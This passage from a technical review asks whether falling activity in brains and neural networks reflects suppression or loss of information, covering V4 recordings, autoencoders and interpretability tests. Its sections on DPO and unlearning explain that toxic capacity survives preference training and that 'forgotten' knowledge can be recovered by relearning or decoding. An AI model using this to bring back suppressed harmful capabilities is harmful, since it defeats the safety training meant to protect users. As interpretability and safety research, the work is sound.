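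Liu and colleagues attribute the sharing to expectations that later brain areas send back to V4. If the first half second of a pattern looks vertical, the rest will probably be vertical too, and feedback can spread that information among neurons. Two results support this explanation. Late in training, redundancy increased during the trial in three of the four cases. Redundancy also did not rise consistently with learning when the monkeys viewed the patterns without having to judge them, whereas it should have risen then too if training had permanently rewired the input to V4.

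In the researchers' own model of 256 neurons, learning increased the information in small groups of neurons but decreased the information in the whole population, leaving it slightly below what the mixing example would predict. The recordings covered only a small sample of V4, so they cannot show whether the total in V4 itself fell. If it did, V4 lost some total information in gaining a code that is easier to read from a few neurons.

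### Correlated units in artificial networks

A trained artificial network normally produces the same activations for the same input, so its units have no noise correlation. Studies of these networks usually measure how units vary together across different inputs, which is closer to signal correlation. A high correlation may mean only that two units respond to the same feature. Without noise, two units with a correlation of 0.99 can still carry separate information if the next layer can use the small difference between them.

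Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, tracked correlations of this kind while a three-layer network learned to recognise handwritten digits. They calculated the correlation between every pair of units over a batch of images, then took the square root of the sum of the squared correlations. Despite the word "coupling" in the title, this measures how similarly units respond, not how strongly they influence one another.

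Correlations spread through the network within about 100 training steps. In networks of up to 400 units, the group of correlated units then shrank and was smaller after 200,000 steps. Accuracy rose quickly while correlations were spreading and more slowly while they were shrinking. In larger networks this pattern was weaker, and correlations were most extensive at the end of training. Liu and Wang interpret the later fall in correlation as the computation becoming less complex, but this assumes that highly correlated units do most of the computing.

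### A penalty on correlation

Training can also reduce correlation deliberately. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested whether this helps with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later performs well on new ones. The training objective included a decorrelation penalty:

penalty = λ × average squared correlation between different hidden units

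Leon combined this penalty with six other mechanisms in networks with 1,000 hidden units and ran each combination 20 times. Two mechanisms, homeostasis and structural plasticity, mattered most. Homeostasis raises the threshold of a unit that is active on more than about 12% of inputs and lowers the threshold of one that is active less often. Structural plasticity keeps only the strongest connections, 35% of them in most experiments.

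In one task, the input was a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first three. Networks with none of the seven mechanisms took an average of 137 passes through the training data to reach perfect accuracy on new examples. Networks with all seven took 18, and those with only homeostasis and structural plasticity took 22. The best combination took 17 and left out the decorrelation penalty. Another combination included the penalty and also took 17, with units about half as correlated (0.066 against 0.129). The two combinations differed in other mechanisms too, but lower correlation wasn't necessary for fast learning in this task.

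The other task was to sort noisy points from four clusters into two classes, with 5% of the training labels wrong. Networks with the decorrelation penalty alone never reached 90% accuracy on new points. But the penalty was weak, and the average absolute correlation in these networks was still 0.45. Networks with homeostasis and gain modulation, which adjusts how strongly units respond, had a correlation of 0.15 without any decorrelation penalty, and they generalised. The penalty's failure therefore doesn't show that a large drop in correlation would be useless.

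Low correlation wasn't essential in this task either. Some networks with structural plasticity but neither homeostasis nor the penalty reached perfect accuracy with a correlation of 0.375, though they took longer to do so. In Leon's experiments, lower correlation was mostly a by-product of controlling how often units were active and which connections they used.

### Coupling between transformer layers

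Coupling between layers is a different quantity from correlation between units. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, measured whether different transformer blocks change the residual stream in similar ways. (A block consists of an attention layer and the MLP layer after it.)

They began with each block's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the block's output changes when each entry of its input changes slightly. They left out the part of the stream that passes the block unchanged. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into pairs of directions. The block responds to the input direction of each pair by writing along the output direction, and a singular value gives the strength of the response. For a block with Jacobian J, its coupling to another block is:

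coupling = 1 − ‖Uᵀ J V − S‖ / (sum of J's K largest singular values)

U and V contain the other block's K strongest output and input directions, and S is a diagonal matrix of J's own K largest singular values. If the two blocks use the same directions in the same order, the coupling is 1. If each block responds to only one direction, the coupling is the cosine similarity between their input directions multiplied by the cosine similarity between their output directions. Dividing J by ten doesn't change the coupling, so the measure doesn't show how strongly a block acts.

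Researchers can calculate this coupling for one token in one prompt, whereas a correlation requires many inputs or repeats. In the picture-naming experiments, the coupling between brain regions described how responses varied together from trial to trial, so it was closer to a noise correlation. Strong coupling also doesn't imply correlated units. If two blocks each add 20% to the stream's first entry and 10% to its second, their coupling is 1 even when the two entries vary independently across inputs.

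Aubry and colleagues compared more than 30 language models and found that those with stronger coupling had higher benchmark scores. Coupling accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, more than parameter count, layer count or residual stream width did. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling started low and rose throughout training, especially between neighbouring blocks. In three small image models, coupling accounted for 93% of the variation in accuracy across training checkpoints.

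None of this shows that coupling improves performance. Accuracy and coupling both rise during training, so checkpoints of the same model would show a strong relationship even if neither affected the other. The language models being compared also had different amounts of training. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 62, while the larger Pythia 12B, trained on 0.3 trillion, scored 39. Longer training could have increased both coupling and scores. A stronger test would change the coupling directly while keeping the model's size and training data the same.

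Still, the results don't support the idea that better networks have more weakly coupled parts. Aubry and colleagues suggest that strong coupling makes blocks partly redundant, which could explain why engineers can often remove or merge some of them with little loss of performance. If so, the better models in their comparison are more redundant, as the monkeys' neurons were after training.

Strong coupling may also increase activity. If every block stretches the same direction by a fraction s, a signal along that direction grows by a factor of (1 + s) per block. This could contribute to the growth of the residual stream from layer to layer, although blocks in real models are only approximately aligned and equal in strength.

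## When an output goes silent, is the information gone?

When an output falls to zero, the state it is read from may still hold the information the output used to show. The information is still there if training changed only the final readout, but it may have faded if training also changed the layers that produce the state. Samanta and colleagues separated these cases in an autoencoder small enough for them to trace each feature's contribution.

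### A silenced output

The autoencoder has 16 inputs, and each input is one feature. A feature is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The network compresses the 16 values into a hidden state h with four dimensions and then reconstructs them:

h = E x

output for feature i = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The encoder E gives each feature a direction in the hidden state. The readout for feature i has its own weights uᵢ and bias bᵢ. Samanta and colleagues gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions of length 0.2. They trained the readouts to reconstruct the input, then added a penalty on B's output and retrained the readouts with the encoder fixed.

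The penalty has 16 times the weight of B's reconstruction error, so the ideal response is the division by 17 described earlier, which leaves detection intact. Training usually lowered the input to B's ReLU instead, until it was negative in almost every case, which made the output zero. As with dormant units, the gradient is then zero, which can stop training from reaching the better solution.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B produces a higher output than a random input without B (ties count as half). Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. Across 100 networks, the silenced output had an average AUROC of 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias that B's readout had before the penalty, raised the average to 0.815.

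The geometry explains why one number can do so much. Leaving out the other 14 features, the input to B's ReLU is:

score = q × (strength of B − strength of A) + bias

In all 100 networks q was positive, so B still raised its own score. Suppose q is 1, the bias after suppression is −1, and the original bias was −0.1:

| Input | Suppressed score | Suppressed output | Output with the original bias | Absolute value of the suppressed score |
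|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A at 0.8 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The suppressed scores are still in the right order, but the ReLU turns them all into zero. Raising the bias lifts the highest scores above zero. This adds the same amount to every score, so it can recover only the information still in their order and cannot correct a wrong order.

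Taking the absolute value of the score also restores the output, but ranks the inputs in the wrong order. B moves a negative score towards zero and A moves it further away, so the output is largest when A is present without B. The AUROC averaged 0.159, and was 0 in every network when the researchers compared inputs containing only B with inputs containing only A. A value so far below chance means that the information is present but reversed, and ranking the same outputs from lowest to highest would give 0.841.

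Both changes raised B's output, so checking only for a rise would count both as recoveries. On inputs without B, however, the average squared error was 0.912 with the absolute value and 0.0014 with the restored bias.

The recovery was also partial. With the detection threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs containing B. One reason is interference from other features. Another is that compression into the hidden state lost some information about B before any suppression took place. For example, an input with A at 0.3 and no B moves the state along the shared line by the same amount as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no readout can distinguish them.

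### Hiding a feature can cost less than erasing it

Samanta and colleagues also removed B's direction from the hidden state. Detection of B fell to chance, but the error on A more than doubled, from 0.0203 to 0.0457, because A also uses that direction. Silencing B at the readout left the error on A unchanged, because A has a separate readout.

The conflict is weaker when the directions overlap only partly. If their cosine similarity is ρ, a linear edit that removes B and leaves A intact must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least:

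1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The factor is 1.25 for a similarity of 0.6 or −0.6 and about 7.1 for 0.99 or −0.99, where the edit greatly amplifies any noise along the stretched directions. If the directions are exactly opposite, no such edit exists. A network that stores many overlapping features can therefore hide a feature more easily than it can erase it.

The opposite directions were not necessary for recovery, however. When A and B were perpendicular, restoring the bias still raised detection to 0.811.

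These experiments could not have shown erasure from the hidden state, because the encoder was fixed and B's contribution to the state could not change. They show how much information can remain in the hidden state when an output is silent, but not whether training tends to preserve that information.

### Different networks, different outcomes

Samanta and colleagues repeated the test with other designs, training 30 networks of each kind:

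| Network | AUROC before suppression | After suppression | After restoring the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Encoder learned first, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Extra trainable layer before the readout | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| GELU output instead of ReLU | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

In the GELU networks, the typical size of B's output fell about twentyfold, from 0.136 to 0.007, while detection hardly changed. GELU turns negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zeros, so different inputs still produce different outputs. Restoring the bias increased the output's typical size to 0.039 without improving detection. For detecting B, the fall was only a change of scale, but the smaller output was nearly useless as an estimate of B's strength.

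The extra layer had the opposite effect. Restoring both the bias and the weights of B's readout raised detection only to 0.688, because suppression had also changed the layer that feeds the readout, so the old readout no longer matched that layer's output.

### Erosion when the encoder can change

In another experiment, the researchers let the encoder learn during suppression, at the same rate as the readouts. The length of B's contribution to the hidden state fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The encoder did not tend to drop B when the researchers continued ordinary training without the penalty.

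The penalty on B's output turned out to be unnecessary, although it seems the obvious cause. Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks in which B was already silent, let the encoder change, and continued training in three ways. First, they trained only the other 15 outputs. Second, they did the same but set B to zero in every input. Third, they trained only B's output, with its penalty.

| Further training | Length of B's contribution | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
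|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs nearly eliminated B's contribution, but only when B appeared in the inputs. The reason is interference. B is independent of the other features, so its contribution cannot help predict them and acts as noise in their readouts. Under simplifying assumptions, the extra error it causes is:

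extra error = (σ² / n) × vᵀ H v

Here v is B's contribution to the hidden state, σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and H records how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Halving v cuts the extra error to a quarter, so training can keep reducing the error by shrinking v. Any part of v that the other outputs don't respond to adds no error, so training leaves it in place. The formula assumes that the readouts stay fixed and that B does not affect which ReLUs are on. Neither assumption holds in the actual networks, so the comparison in the table is stronger evidence than the formula.

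Ordinary training preserves B in the encoder because losing it would increase the error in B's own output. Silencing that output largely removes this pressure, but B still interferes with the other outputs, so continued training can erode a feature whose output is silent. Here, a fall in internal activity also makes other computations more accurate, although the gain was small. Training the other outputs reduced their error from 0.0228 to 0.0152, but with B set to zero it still fell to 0.0162, so most of the improvement probably came from rearranging the other features.

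A tree probe, which combines many small decision trees and can learn nonlinear patterns, could still detect B from the eroded signal, with an AUROC of 0.718. This is probably because about a fifth of inputs contain none of the other 15 features. For those inputs, the hidden state is exactly zero without B, so even a tiny deviation from zero shows that B is present.

Detection then fell to chance when the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original typical size. The same noise had barely affected the probe when B's contribution was at full length. The information survives in an exact calculation, but a component that reads a slightly noisy state could not use it.

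### Preference training and toxic text

Researchers don't know every feature's direction in a language model in advance, so they have to use the weights and activations to infer what training changed. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium to avoid toxic text, then studied what had changed inside it. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

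Each MLP neuron multiplies its output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Before DPO, the researchers had found neurons whose output vectors make insults and swear words more likely. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged. Throughout the model, the cosine similarity between the weights before and after DPO was above 0.99.

The toxic neurons' activations did fall, however. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which then activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Much of the shift came through nearly inactive neurons with slightly negative activations, so a change in a neuron's output vector pushed the stream in the opposite direction. For example, if a neuron's activation is −0.1, changing its output vector by −1 along some direction adds 0.1 to the stream along that direction.

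The neurons had become quiet because the model bypassed them. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text. When they made a few of the neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

In a later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agreed that the capacity remains but found that the quiet neurons explain only a small part of the improvement. They used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with values from another. In four models from before DPO, they set the toxic neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced about 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium and only about 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

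Most of the rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the MLP layers. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from a toxicity direction and whether its activation was positive or negative:

| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
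| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | Smaller |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls | Larger |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | Larger |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | Smaller |

In Llama-3.1-8B, each group contained about a quarter of these neurons, so roughly half of them reduced toxicity by becoming more active in absolute terms. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two. That comparison makes the explanation look slightly stronger than it is, because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted towards toxicity, which made up between 42% and 48% of neurons in every model.

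A model can therefore suppress a kind of output without becoming less active overall, and reduced activity in the neurons most associated with that output may contribute little to the suppression. Yang and colleagues describe the capacity for toxic output as thinly masked, and suggest that small disturbances in many parts of the model could expose it again.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

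Unlike DPO, unlearning is meant to delete information. The model should then behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, such as private information, while keeping its other abilities. Developers usually judge the result by the model's answers.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether brief further training restores forgotten material. One common unlearning method lowered the Yi-6B model's accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Retraining on the material once raised accuracy to about 77%.

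This result alone is ambiguous, because the model may have relearned the material from the data. Recovery from unrelated data is better evidence that something remained, since that data doesn't contain the answers. Xu and colleagues also found improvement with unrelated data, though it was slower.

They also found that a collapse in performance can be reversible. After a series of unlearning requests, some models did badly on both the material to be forgotten and the material to be kept, but regained both with further training. Others never recovered, so they had permanently lost the material to be kept as well. Permanent loss of only the intended material was very rare, and the researchers report one case where it seemed to happen.

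A theorem in Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, shows how a model's state can contain information that doesn't appear in its output. A language model converts its logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding the same number to every logit has no effect. Logits of 2 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 5 and 4. If some direction in the final state raises all the logits equally, the state can hold any amount of information along that direction without affecting the next token.

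The theorem proves that such a separation is possible, but it doesn't show that unlearning produces it. Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for it in unlearned models by training a small decoder on each layer's states for some of the forgotten questions and testing it on the others. In one example, an unlearned model gave the wrong year for an event in a news story, while a decoder applied to a layer shortly before the last one gave the right year. They report that substantial information was recoverable across three benchmarks and several unlearning methods.

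They also developed a training method that penalises whatever such decoders can extract. Models trained this way resisted relearning better than those trained with an earlier method designed for that purpose. After further training, the new method's models reproduced 61% less of the forgotten text word for word, but scored only 19% lower on questions about its content. Wording may therefore be easier to remove than facts.

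Erasure can also be a matter of degree. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared three versions of a model. One had learned everything, one had never seen the material to be forgotten, and one had learned it and then undergone unlearning. Their measure works in three steps:

1. Insert a layer's state from the model that never saw the material into the model that learned everything, and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer drops.
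2. Do the same with the state from the unlearned model.
3. Divide the second drop by the first, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and average it over the layers that matter, giving more weight to those with a larger first drop.

A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's states are no more useful for the answer than those of a model that never saw it. If the first drop is 1.3 and the second is 0.3, the layer scores 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, so most of the knowledge is still there.

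The score distinguished models trained with the material from models trained without it better than any of 19 other measures, with an AUROC of 0.971. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. Eight unlearning methods, each using the settings that did best on the usual tests, scored between 0.25 and 0.87, and only two scored above the threshold. The lowest-scoring method trains the model to answer "I don't know".

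Results varied even within one model trained to answer "I don't know". Questions with a yes or no answer scored 0.62, while those about names, titles and other facts scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a yes or no, which forces a change deeper in the network. They suggest that it doesn't contradict a person's name, so training changes only what the model outputs.

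The estimate of how much knowledge was erased also depended on the readout. For one forgotten answer, applying the model's final unembedding matrix to the middle layers gave an estimate of 80%, while patching gave 21%. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the later layers of the original model could still decode it but the fixed matrix could not.

A high score is also ambiguous. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so a model with badly damaged states scores the same as one that has cleanly forgotten. The study used a single benchmark of questions about invented authors, and most of its models had only about a billion parameters.

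The size of the change in a model's activity is a poor guide to how much the model has forgotten. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly changes the few directions along which the model's internal states vary most, and that further training easily reverses those changes. The minor directions change little, and because they account for little of the overall variation, a measure of total activity would barely reflect the information they still contain.

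### Memory in silent networks

In the networks described so far, the hidden information was in the activations of some layer. A recurrent network can also hold information when all its units are silent, if its connections change temporarily with use. Neuroscientists call this activity-silent memory.

Suppose a network has two groups of neurons, and an item activates the first. The connections within that group temporarily strengthen from 1 to 1.5, and then the neurons fall silent. A recording of their activity would show no trace of the item. But if a general input of 10 reaches both groups, the first receives 15 and the second 10, so the first group's stronger response shows which item came earlier.

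In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (2019), Nicolas Masse and colleagues tested whether training produces this kind of memory. They trained recurrent networks whose connections could change temporarily on several memory tasks. The connections could hold an item without sustained activity when the network only had to keep it for a short delay. Sustained activity emerged when the network had to manipulate the item, and it increased with the amount of manipulation the task required. Low activity during a delay can therefore be a real saving when the network only has to store information, but it seems less suitable when the network also has to compute with that information.

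Unlike the networks of Stroud and colleagues, which still received the colour, these had to retain the item after the input had gone.

In *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh (2026) studied when activity returns after complete silence. They simulated 2,000 randomly connected neurons, four fifths of them excitatory and the rest inhibitory. A neuron fires when its total input exceeds 5. Its outgoing connections then stay active for five time steps if it is excitatory and seven if it is inhibitory. Each active excitatory connection adds 1 to the receiving neuron's input, and each active inhibitory one subtracts 4.

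The researchers activated a random 2% of the neurons once and gave no further input. Activity spread and then died out. In some runs it never came back, while in others it restarted by itself a few steps later. When activity stopped, every neuron was at zero in both cases, so no one could predict the outcome from the activations.

The connections could still hold information after the output went silent, because many were still active. Suppose a silent neuron has eight active excitatory connections, which each add 1 to its input, and one active inhibitory connection, which subtracts 4. The total input is 4, which is too low for the neuron to fire. If the inhibitory connection expires first, the input rises to 8 and the neuron fires.

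A restart also requires neurons that can pass the activity on. In this model, a neuron whose outgoing connections are still active can fire again, but firing does not renew them. Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh therefore counted the excitatory neurons whose outgoing connections had expired and that the remaining active connections could make fire. Across 2,000 runs, this count at the first silence predicted with an AUROC of 0.989 whether activity would return.

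Starting with more activity did not help. When the researchers activated half the neurons, activity never returned because too few neurons had connections available for reuse. The count was less reliable near the boundary. In two runs with the same count of 10, activity restarted in the one where the first neurons to fire could bring 24 others above the threshold, but not in the one where they could bring only 1.

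The model shows that a silent network's later activity can depend on its connections, but it does not model memory for a particular item. The network had no training and no task, and the neurons active after a restart overlapped little with those stimulated at the beginning. The network kept its ability to become active again, which does not require retaining which input it first received.

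## Which tests tell suppression from loss?

Researchers can test whether a fall in activity reflects suppression or loss by reading the network's internal state with a separate predictor, or by changing part of the network and seeing how the output responds. Both kinds of test can mislead, so a convincing diagnosis usually needs more than one test.

### Probes and their controls

If a probe predicts a property correctly on new inputs, the state contains information about that property or about something correlated with it. But a flexible probe can also score well by memorising labels. To measure how much memorising contributes, researchers use a control task, in which they give each word a random label, train the same probe on those labels, and compare the scores. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, while a small probe scores 90% and 55%. The small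 probe's result is better evidence about the network, despite its lower score on the real labels.

An untrained network is another useful comparison, because training need not be the cause of a loss. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, among layers that combine neighbouring positions in the image, the recoverable share of the variance fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. But wherever a layer had more outputs than its input had main directions of variation, almost everything was recoverable at any depth.

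Spiridonov and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with random weights in the layer. In one version, they adjusted the biases so that the random layer's units were active as often as the trained layer's, and this lowered recoverability. Sparser activity can thus reduce what a decoder can recover about a layer's input, whether or not the network needs the lost information.

A failed probe does not prove that information is absent. Spiridonov and colleagues found that wider decoders kept recovering more information from narrow layers, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. A probe's score can also fall while its target stays the same. When Samanta and colleagues trained an autoencoder's other outputs with feature B always at zero, B's contribution to the hidden state did not change, but a linear probe detected B less well. A tree probe scored almost the same as before. Training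 had changed how the network stored the other features, which probably made B harder for the linear probe to separate from them.

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be as simple or as powerful as possible, but the choice depends on the claim being tested. Showing that information is lost requires the most powerful probe available, because a weaker one could miss information that is still there. If the claim is that the network can still use the information, the probe must be no more powerful than the layers that would read it.

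Even a simple probe can find information that the network never uses. Stroud and colleagues could easily read the width of a shape from their networks when noise and the activity penalty were low, although width never affected the reward. A probe may also succeed by using information already available elsewhere. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this by comparing a probe that receives only a baseline, such as the current word, with one that also receives the state. If the word alone gives 85% accuracy and adding the state gives 93%, the state contributes 8 percentage points.

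### Erasing a concept

To test whether a network uses some information, researchers can erase it and check whether the output changes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest linear edit that hides a concept from linear predictors:

edited state = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average state. W rescales the state so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The edit subtracts the result from the original state. Belrose and colleagues applied this edit at every layer of language models to measure how much the models rely on parts of speech.

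Linear predictors of a concept cannot beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the concept. This theorem applies to convex measures of error, which include the usual training losses, but not to nonlinear predictors. Suppose a state is 0 when a concept is absent and either 1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. Both averages are 0, so linear predictors do no better than a constant guess by these measures, but squaring the state detects the concept perfectly.

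The guarantee does not cover every use of a linear score either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that scores with equal averages can still tend to rank inputs with the concept above those without it. Suppose the state is always 0 for inputs without the concept. For inputs with it, the state is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a random input with the concept outranks one without it 75% of the time, an AUROC of 0.75.

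The network may still be using the concept nonlinearly even if such an edit leaves the output unchanged. The edit may also change the output by damaging something else. For example, when Samanta and colleagues applied LEACE to feature B, the error on feature A more than doubled, as it had when they removed B's direction.

### Ablation and compensation

Ablation tests whether a particular component caused a fall in activity. If silencing the component brings back a distractor and makes the target harder to read, the component was suppressing interference. If the target comes back instead, the component was removing information the task needs.

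When a test replaces a component's activation, the result depends on the replacement value. If a unit normally varies between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a zero from it, so the damage from setting it to zero may come from the strange value itself. Using the unit's average avoids this problem, but not for a unit that is always either 0 or 10, because the average falls between them. Using the unit's value from another input gives later layers a value that the unit normally produces.

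Other components can also compensate for an ablation. The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small, described earlier, lowers a repeated word's logit less when earlier components predict that word less strongly. Suppose an earlier component adds 2 to the logit of "love" and the head subtracts 1.2. If researchers ablate the earlier component, the head might subtract only 0.2, so the logit falls by 1 even though that component was adding 2. Holding the head at its original activation during the ablation would reveal the full effect.

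Compensation can also hide a suppressor's effect. When Janiak and colleagues stopped the six heads in GELU-4L from erasing the early head's output, that output still shrank in later layers. A measurement at the end of the model would have understated the six heads' role. A weak ablation result is poor evidence that a component is unimportant unless researchers also check how later components responded.

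### Patching and restoration

Activation patching uses values from a real run to test whether a fall in activation is enough to explain a change in behaviour. Yang and colleagues used it to rule out lower activation in toxic neurons as the main explanation for the fall in toxicity after preference training.

Patched values can still produce a combination that never occurs in normal use. Suppose two units always have equal activations, and a later unit computes ReLU(first − second), so it is always silent. If researchers patch a 3 into the first unit while the second stays at 1, the later unit outputs 2 and may change the answer through a path the network never uses. Patching larger parts of the state together reduces this risk but makes it harder to tell which part mattered.

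If a readout has gone silent, researchers can restore its old bias or its gain, meaning how strongly it responds. The result can depend on which parameter they restore. In the autoencoders with a silenced output, Samanta and colleagues recovered most of the detection of B by restoring the bias, but restoring the weights alone raised the AUROC only to 0.557. Restoring both recovered detection fully. One failed restoration is therefore weak evidence of loss, especially if training has also changed earlier layers.

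The absolute-value control showed that a larger output isn't enough to establish recovery. The test must also include realistic inputs without the target. Across the full set of 100 autoencoders, the restored output distinguished inputs containing only B from inputs containing only A with an AUROC of 0.946. The AUROC fell to 0.815 on ordinary mixtures of features, where interference from other features made detection harder. Restoration also requires a saved copy of the earlier parameters, which outside researchers may not have.

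### Rescaling and noise

Rescaling multiplies the whole state by one number to return it to its earlier length. If this restores the earlier state or output, the drop in length was only a change of scale. If different features shrank by different amounts, no single number can restore them all. Rescaling can also push a state outside its normal range, as when Zhang and colleagues shrank a reasoning model's longest states so much that its text broke down.

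Adding noise shows whether a signal is still strong enough to use. The noise must have the same absolute size before and after activity falls. If researchers halved the noise along with the state, the test could not detect that the signal had become more fragile. Added noise revealed the weakness of the eroded feature in the autoencoders. However, researchers choose how much noise to add, and a network that normally runs without noise may not need a signal that withstands that much.

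### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches usually require researchers to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of feature directions from a network's activations and measures how strongly each feature is active on each input. Researchers can then check whether the target's features kept their strength while others weakened.

However, an autoencoder trained before a change can misread the states that follow it. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, showed that some sparse autoencoders learn a bias that cancels the average interference a feature receives. In the two-feature example, this bias would be −1.2 if the distractor always had a strength of 2. The autoencoder would then estimate the target correctly:

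4.2 − 1.2 = 3

After the network cuts the distractor to 0.2, the same calculation gives 3.12 − 1.2 = 1.92. The autoencoder's estimate of the target would fall by more than a third, even though only the distractor had changed. Retraining the autoencoder on the new states could fix the bias but might also change its features, which would make the comparison harder.

An autoencoder may also split one of the network's features into several, or partly absorb it into another. And it never reconstructs the network's state perfectly, so a feature that seems missing may still be present in the part it leaves out.

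### Measuring interference

Overlap between two directions causes interference only when both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define the effective interference between two features as:

effective interference = overlap × frequency × magnitude

Overlap is the dot product of the two features' directions, each scaled to length 1. Frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active. Magnitude is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If two features have an overlap of 0.1 and are active together on half of all inputs with a magnitude of 1, their effective interference is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. A pair with the same overlap that is active together on 1% of inputs with a magnitude of 50 also has an effective interference of 0.05. The three factors are worth reporting separately because the first pair causes frequent small errors and the second causes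 rare large ones.

Overlap alone can suggest the wrong trend in interference. Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the language model Pythia-160M. Total squared overlap between the features rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. Training had mainly separated the features that were often active together.

In the two-feature example, the overlap is 0.6 and the strengths are 3 and 2. If both features are always active, effective interference is 3.6. Cutting the distractor to a tenth of its strength reduces this to 0.36, but halving the whole state also reduces it, to 0.9, and removing the target reduces it to zero. A fall in effective interference is therefore evidence of suppression only if the target keeps its earlier strength. The inputs must also stay the same, because effective interference also falls when the distractor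 appears less often in the data, even if the network suppresses nothing.

Positive and negative interactions need separate totals because they partly cancel when added. In the autoencoders that could read and write features along different directions, the magnitudes of the two kinds added up to 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, but the net figure was only about 15–25%. An interaction's sign shows only whether two features together lengthen or shorten the reconstructed state, not whether the interaction is harmful.

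The measure also describes only the features, but the interference a component receives depends on how much its readout direction overlaps with the distractor. In the example, a readout along (1, −0.75) receives no interference from the distractor, even though the effective interference between the features is 3.6.

### The dispute over compression

Mutual information seems to offer a way around the choice of probe. It measures how much an ideal observer of the state would learn about the input:

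I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input X, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the state T. The information bottleneck theory holds that a good state keeps the information needed for the answer and discards the rest. If so, a fall in information about the input could indicate efficient learning.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported such a fall. They trained small networks to classify 4,096 input patterns into two groups. The hidden units used tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin an activation fell into. Information about the correct answer rose early in training. Information about the input fell in a much longer second phase. The researchers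 suggested that this compression was largely why the networks did not overfit.

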